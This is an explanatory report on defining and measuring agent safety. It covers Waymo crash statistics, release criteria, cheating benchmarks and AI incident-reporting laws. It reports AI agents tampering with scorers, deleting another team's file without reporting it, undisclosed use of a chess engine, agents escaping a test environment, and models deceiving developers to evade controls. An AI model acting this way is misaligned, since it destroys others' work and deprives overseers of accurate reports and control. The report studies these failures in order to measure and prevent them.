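| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

Training on advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material resembling the test, although in the advice examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate audit of its behaviour. Training on cases like the test had lowered the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere, which could lead a designer to think the agent was safer than it was.

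The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. Claude produced the advice by drafting each reply and then rewriting it to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, close to its original rate.

OpenAI has found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution about irreversible harm. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and significantly worse on three. When the conversations concerned only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

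Both studies suggest that good judgement can carry over into new situations, but neither eliminated bad conduct. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the health training only raised the model's score for not cheating from 13.6% to 40.0%. Anthropic had been using methods like those of Kutasov and colleagues in its safety training before Mythos 5 attacked the software project. AISI has since improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests, on the principle that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

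## Checking the definition against what happens in use

Once an agent is in use, its designers can check whether it meets their definition of safety and whether meeting that definition prevents harm. The second check takes longer because the worst harms are usually the rarest. A record without deaths may be too short to show that the definition prevents them.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital robot has the same chance $p$ of breaking someone's bone on every run. The chance of $n$ runs in a row without a fracture is $(1-p)^n$. If some value of $p$ makes that chance smaller than 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so engineers who have one can reject that value with 95% confidence. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

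$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $p$ when $p$ is small. This formula produced the limit of three fractures per 1,000 runs for the hospital's policy A. Every fracture raises the bound, to about $4.7/n$ after one and $6.3/n$ after two.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have needed to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would have taken 100 test cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

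Waymo's fleet has now covered about that distance. Its safety data page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and the company has been adding roughly four million a week. But 275 million miles is enough only if there were no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate also covers rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

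The rule also assumes a constant $p$, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and points out that studies of earlier safety technology even pooled different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the total is much weaker evidence about the latest version, which would need more than a year to drive 275 million miles by itself.

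### Crash rates by severity

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. Waymo sorts its crashes into overlapping tiers and compares each with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The rates below are per million miles.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
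| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the fleet's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The top row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper end is a reduction of about 85%. The evidence is weaker in some cities. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction because it had no crashes with a serious injury, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no such crashes over that distance.

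A designer who saw only the 82% figure for all injuries would not know how much the mix of crashes has changed, or have a reason to investigate why. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The two airbag rows may differ for the same reason. When a crash involving a Waymo sets off an airbag, the Waymo's own airbags deploy only about one time in six, compared with two in three for the human benchmark. Many of the people still exposed to these crashes are therefore in other vehicles. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so we can't tell from these figures whether its cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

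In a count of every collision, minor ones would almost completely obscure the serious ones. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has to report, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. These collisions usually leave dents and scratches.

The benchmark is open to dispute on several points.

- *Unreported crashes.* Police never hear of an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries to allow for them. Without this correction the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The estimate is national and may not fit each city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably favours the human drivers.
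- *Which humans.* The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. An insurance study that it describes does compare its cars with recent models, over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 90% lower than for those, and 92% lower than for all cars.
- *Empty cars.* A Waymo between trips has nobody inside to hurt. This can't explain the airbag results, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.
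- *Where and when.* Waymo adjusts for the districts its cars drive in, but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars keep to urban roads that have been mapped in advance.
- *Crashes without contact.* If a driver swerves to avoid a Waymo and hits someone else, the comparison leaves the crash out, because police records leave out vehicles that nobody touched.

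None of these seems large enough to reverse the result for injuries. They matter more for judging whether the true figure is nearer 70% or 80%, or for applying it to a new city.

### Waymo's guidelines for approving a release

A new version's crash rate can be measured only once it is on the road, but someone has to decide beforehand whether to release it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo makes that decision by reviewing each release against twelve criteria.

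| Criterion | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers have analysed hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | They have dealt with weaknesses according to how feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Each requirement passes its test, or the company tracks the remaining risk |
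| Collision avoidance | When other road users cause a conflict, the car compares well enough with a model of an attentive human |
| Predicted collision risk | Forecast collisions per million miles, by severity, compare well with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars stay within target rates |
| Rules of the road | The car passes tests of traffic law and meets targets for the rules given priority |
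| Vulnerable road users | A separate review covers conduct near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Tests cover the foreseeable situations most likely to injure someone badly |
| Conservative severity estimates | Staff rate each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly do, and resolve it |
| Risk management | Any risk still above "very low" goes to review, with a deadline |
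| Field safety | Staff monitor cars in service and can suspend some or all of them |

This list contains most of the distinctions that a definition of safety needs. It includes both pass-or-fail requirements and graded rates, and it treats blocking traffic as a safety issue even when nobody crashes. It has no formula for combining the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues call the final judgement a "qualitative aggregation" and say that no criterion formally takes priority over the rest, although a single event has blocked a release in the past.

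Three parties take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior staff from different departments reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and the release, and is accountable for the outcome. The company sets or reconfirms targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to change the pass mark after the results are known.

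The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude driving in dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, allow fewer miles in a city where the cars are less proven, and introduce the software a few cars at a time. A mileage cap doesn't change the risk per mile, but it limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect.

Waymo bases its forecasts on collisions and near-collisions in testing and earlier service, and on simulations of how those events could have gone. During the rollout, staff check whether the new version performs as forecast, and the published crash rates provide a slower check on the whole approach. Waymo publishes the crash rates but not the targets, and the paper doesn't compare any particular forecast with what happened later, so outsiders can follow only part of this process. The people who write Waymo's safety case work separately from those who run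 the methods, but both groups are inside the company. The software release that led to the school-bus recall went into service the same year the paper appeared.

A gradual rollout also provides little evidence about serious harm. If a new release drives a million miles without seriously injuring anyone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 14 times the human benchmark. The release would have to drive 14 million miles without such a crash to bring the bound down to the human rate. Until then, staff have to rely on more frequent events.

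### Near misses and broken rules as early signs

Safety engineers call events such as near misses, hard braking and traffic violations *leading indicators*. These are useful only if their rate rises and falls with the rate of harm.

In 1931 Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety programmes took this to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. Waymo's figures are a counterexample to any fixed ratio. If serious crashes had fallen only as much as all injury crashes, the fleet would have had about ten serious crashes instead of three, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in a hundred. Judging the fleet by its injury crashes would therefore have overstated the danger of serious ones. Counting contacts would have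 understated the danger of the hospital's policy C, which touched people least often but was the only policy to break a bone.

There is better evidence that near misses predict crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies*, used recordings from 100 ordinary cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Drivers who had more near-crashes also had more crashes. Near-crashes tended to understate how much danger a factor such as distraction added, so they were better for detecting a risk than for measuring it. Most of the recorded crashes were minor, so these results don't establish that near-crashes predict serious injury.

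The case for counting broken rules is stronger when breaking the rule could plausibly lead to injury. Passing a stopped school bus could, even if no injuries are on record, but stopping a few centimetres over a painted line has no plausible link to injury. It helps to write down beforehand how the event is supposed to lead to harm, then check the intermediate steps, such as how often a child was close enough to be hit by a car that passed a bus.

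An indicator can also stop working once an agent trains on it, as the contact count did when the hospital robot learned to hit people with its side. Designers can guard against this by keeping some indicators out of training and using them only for checking.

### What a count of cheating leaves open

For software agents, the nearest thing to a public crash rate is how often they break rules in tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

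A difference that large is informative however one defines cheating, but small differences are not, because each variant of a scenario ran five times and the confidence intervals are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happened. An agent that cheats in every run of one scenario and nowhere else gets the same 4% as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. An operator could keep the first agent away from that kind of task, but would have to watch the second all the time.

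The score also doesn't reflect severity. According to Faisal, it covers agents that tamper with the program scoring them, reach a goal in a way that undermines it, or cross a boundary they shouldn't. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. That run counts the same as one in which an agent fooled a scorer and damaged nothing. A model that cheats in 2% of runs by destroying other people's work could do more harm than one that cheats in 20% by inflating its own scores. The same tracker also ranks models differently depending on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the text they read.

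*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents and uses a language model to rate the severity of the harm in each. It does not measure how often these harms occur.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 40.7% |
| Minor | A loss the user could recover from | 38.1% |
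| Significant | Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |

The remaining 0.7% have no rating. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about a lost database than a clumsy edit, so severe cases may be over-represented. We also don't know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Multiplying Gray Swan's rates by these shares would not give a valid rate of severe harm, because the two sources count different events in different settings. A company that wants such a rate has to log its own agents' tasks and rate the damage in each violation.

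Counts of cheating also depend on who or what detects it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and language models can be unreliable judges, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. The resulting count is reliable only for the planted loopholes. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of cheating in one of its analyses, but warned that its tool could have missed some, and that its figures counted detections and were not an "absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

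Sometimes an agent appears to break a rule because the rule is unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model is told it is being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. The 95% upper bound on its rate of use is then 45% (the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few games), still far below the 20 out of 20 seen without the definition. Some of what the original test counted as cheating apparently came from how Astra interpreted an unclear instruction, though that is a weaker excuse for not disclosing the program.

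There is some evidence that minor cheating is an early sign of worse behaviour. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* examines the same link with 8,993 tasks written by language models and reports that the cheating generalises. Both studies examine how training on cheating affects a model, so they don't establish that the model with the higher score on a public test will do more damage in an office.

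### When the law requires a report

Legislators have had to draw their own lines between events that matter and events that don't. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a *serious incident* as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health";
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
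- "serious harm to property or the environment".

Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report incidents. For high-risk systems, they generally have 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone died and 2 if it involved critical infrastructure.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which take more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*. The first is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The second is tampering with or stealing a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if someone is hurt or killed as a result. The third is harm from a *catastrophic risk* that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving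 its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state laws, summarises the catastrophic threshold as injury to 50 or more people or a billion dollars in damage. The statute is slightly stricter, requiring "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from one incident. The harm must also result from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

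New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states shorten this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, this urgent report goes to an appropriate authority such as the police, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

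On a plain reading, and assuming that each law covers the system in question, the definitions sort some examples as follows.

| Event | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot's mistake leads to one death | Report | No report |
| A model escapes its developer's control and breaks someone's arm | Report, if the harm is serious | Report |
| A hiring system unlawfully rejects applicants because of their sex | Report | No report |
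| An agent deletes another team's file | No report, unless the loss is serious | No report |
| Agents in a test break into another company's computers and hurt nobody | Depends on the damage and on whose data they reached | Only if the part about deception applies |

The last row resembles the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment. The two states' thresholds depend on both severity and cause, so one broken arm can count while 50 deaths from bad medical advice do not. This makes sense for laws about catastrophe, but it means an absence of reports is almost no evidence about ordinary harm.

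The threshold for reporting is much lower for driverless cars in the United States. A federal order requires companies to report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury or property damage, so Waymo's crash rates can include many scratches. Even this order doesn't require a report when a car passes a stopped school bus without touching anything. Designers therefore need their own log, with a lower threshold than any of these laws set.

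### Revising the definition

Some signs that a definition needs revising appear before anyone is badly hurt:

- people report harm or obstruction that the agent's record shows as a normal run;
- violations fall but injuries don't, or the reverse;
- the agent's speeds, payments or distances bunch up just inside a threshold;
- results differ from the forecast by more than chance would explain;
- reviewers who agree on the facts disagree about whether a rule was broken;
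- the agent moves to a new city, building or kind of task.

After an incident, a company could do more than add a rule against exactly what happened. In the case of the deleted file in the shared storage area, suppose the company's definition had said only that the agent must not delete files less than 30 days old, and the lost file was 40 days old.

1. *Limit the damage.* The company stops the agent from deleting shared files and restores what it can.
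2. *Find out what happened from records the agent can't alter.* Here these are the server's log and the other team's account. The agent's own report would have been no use, since it never filed one.
3. *Score the event under the old definition before changing anything.* The deletion has a cost of 0, so the definition has a gap. If it had a cost of 1 and the agent went ahead anyway, the wording would be sound and the fault would lie in the training, the budget or the safeguards. If the log had given the file's age wrongly, the fault would lie in the measurement.
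4. *Draft a change that covers the hazard.* The hazard is deleting something that other people still need. A new rule could forbid deleting any file that another team has opened in the past 90 days, unless that team agrees.
5. *Try the change on old records.* The company counts how many harmful deletions the rule would have caught and how many harmless ones it would have blocked. If it would have stopped nearly all deletions, staff will soon find ways round it.
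6. *Run the new measure beside the old one.* Waymo usually brings in new criteria for information only, and they join the formal review once they have proved themselves. The company should set the new target before it sees how the next version of the agent scores.
7. *Publish what changed.* In its release notes, Waymo (2025) recorded that it had added serious injuries and types of crash to its downloadable comparisons. Without such notes, readers can mistake a change in counting for a change in safety.
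8. *Decide how long a clean record has to be.* If the agent had been deleting a needed file about once in 2,000 clear-outs, the rule of three requires 6,000 clear-outs without another before the company can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all. At 20 clear-outs a day, that takes 300 days.
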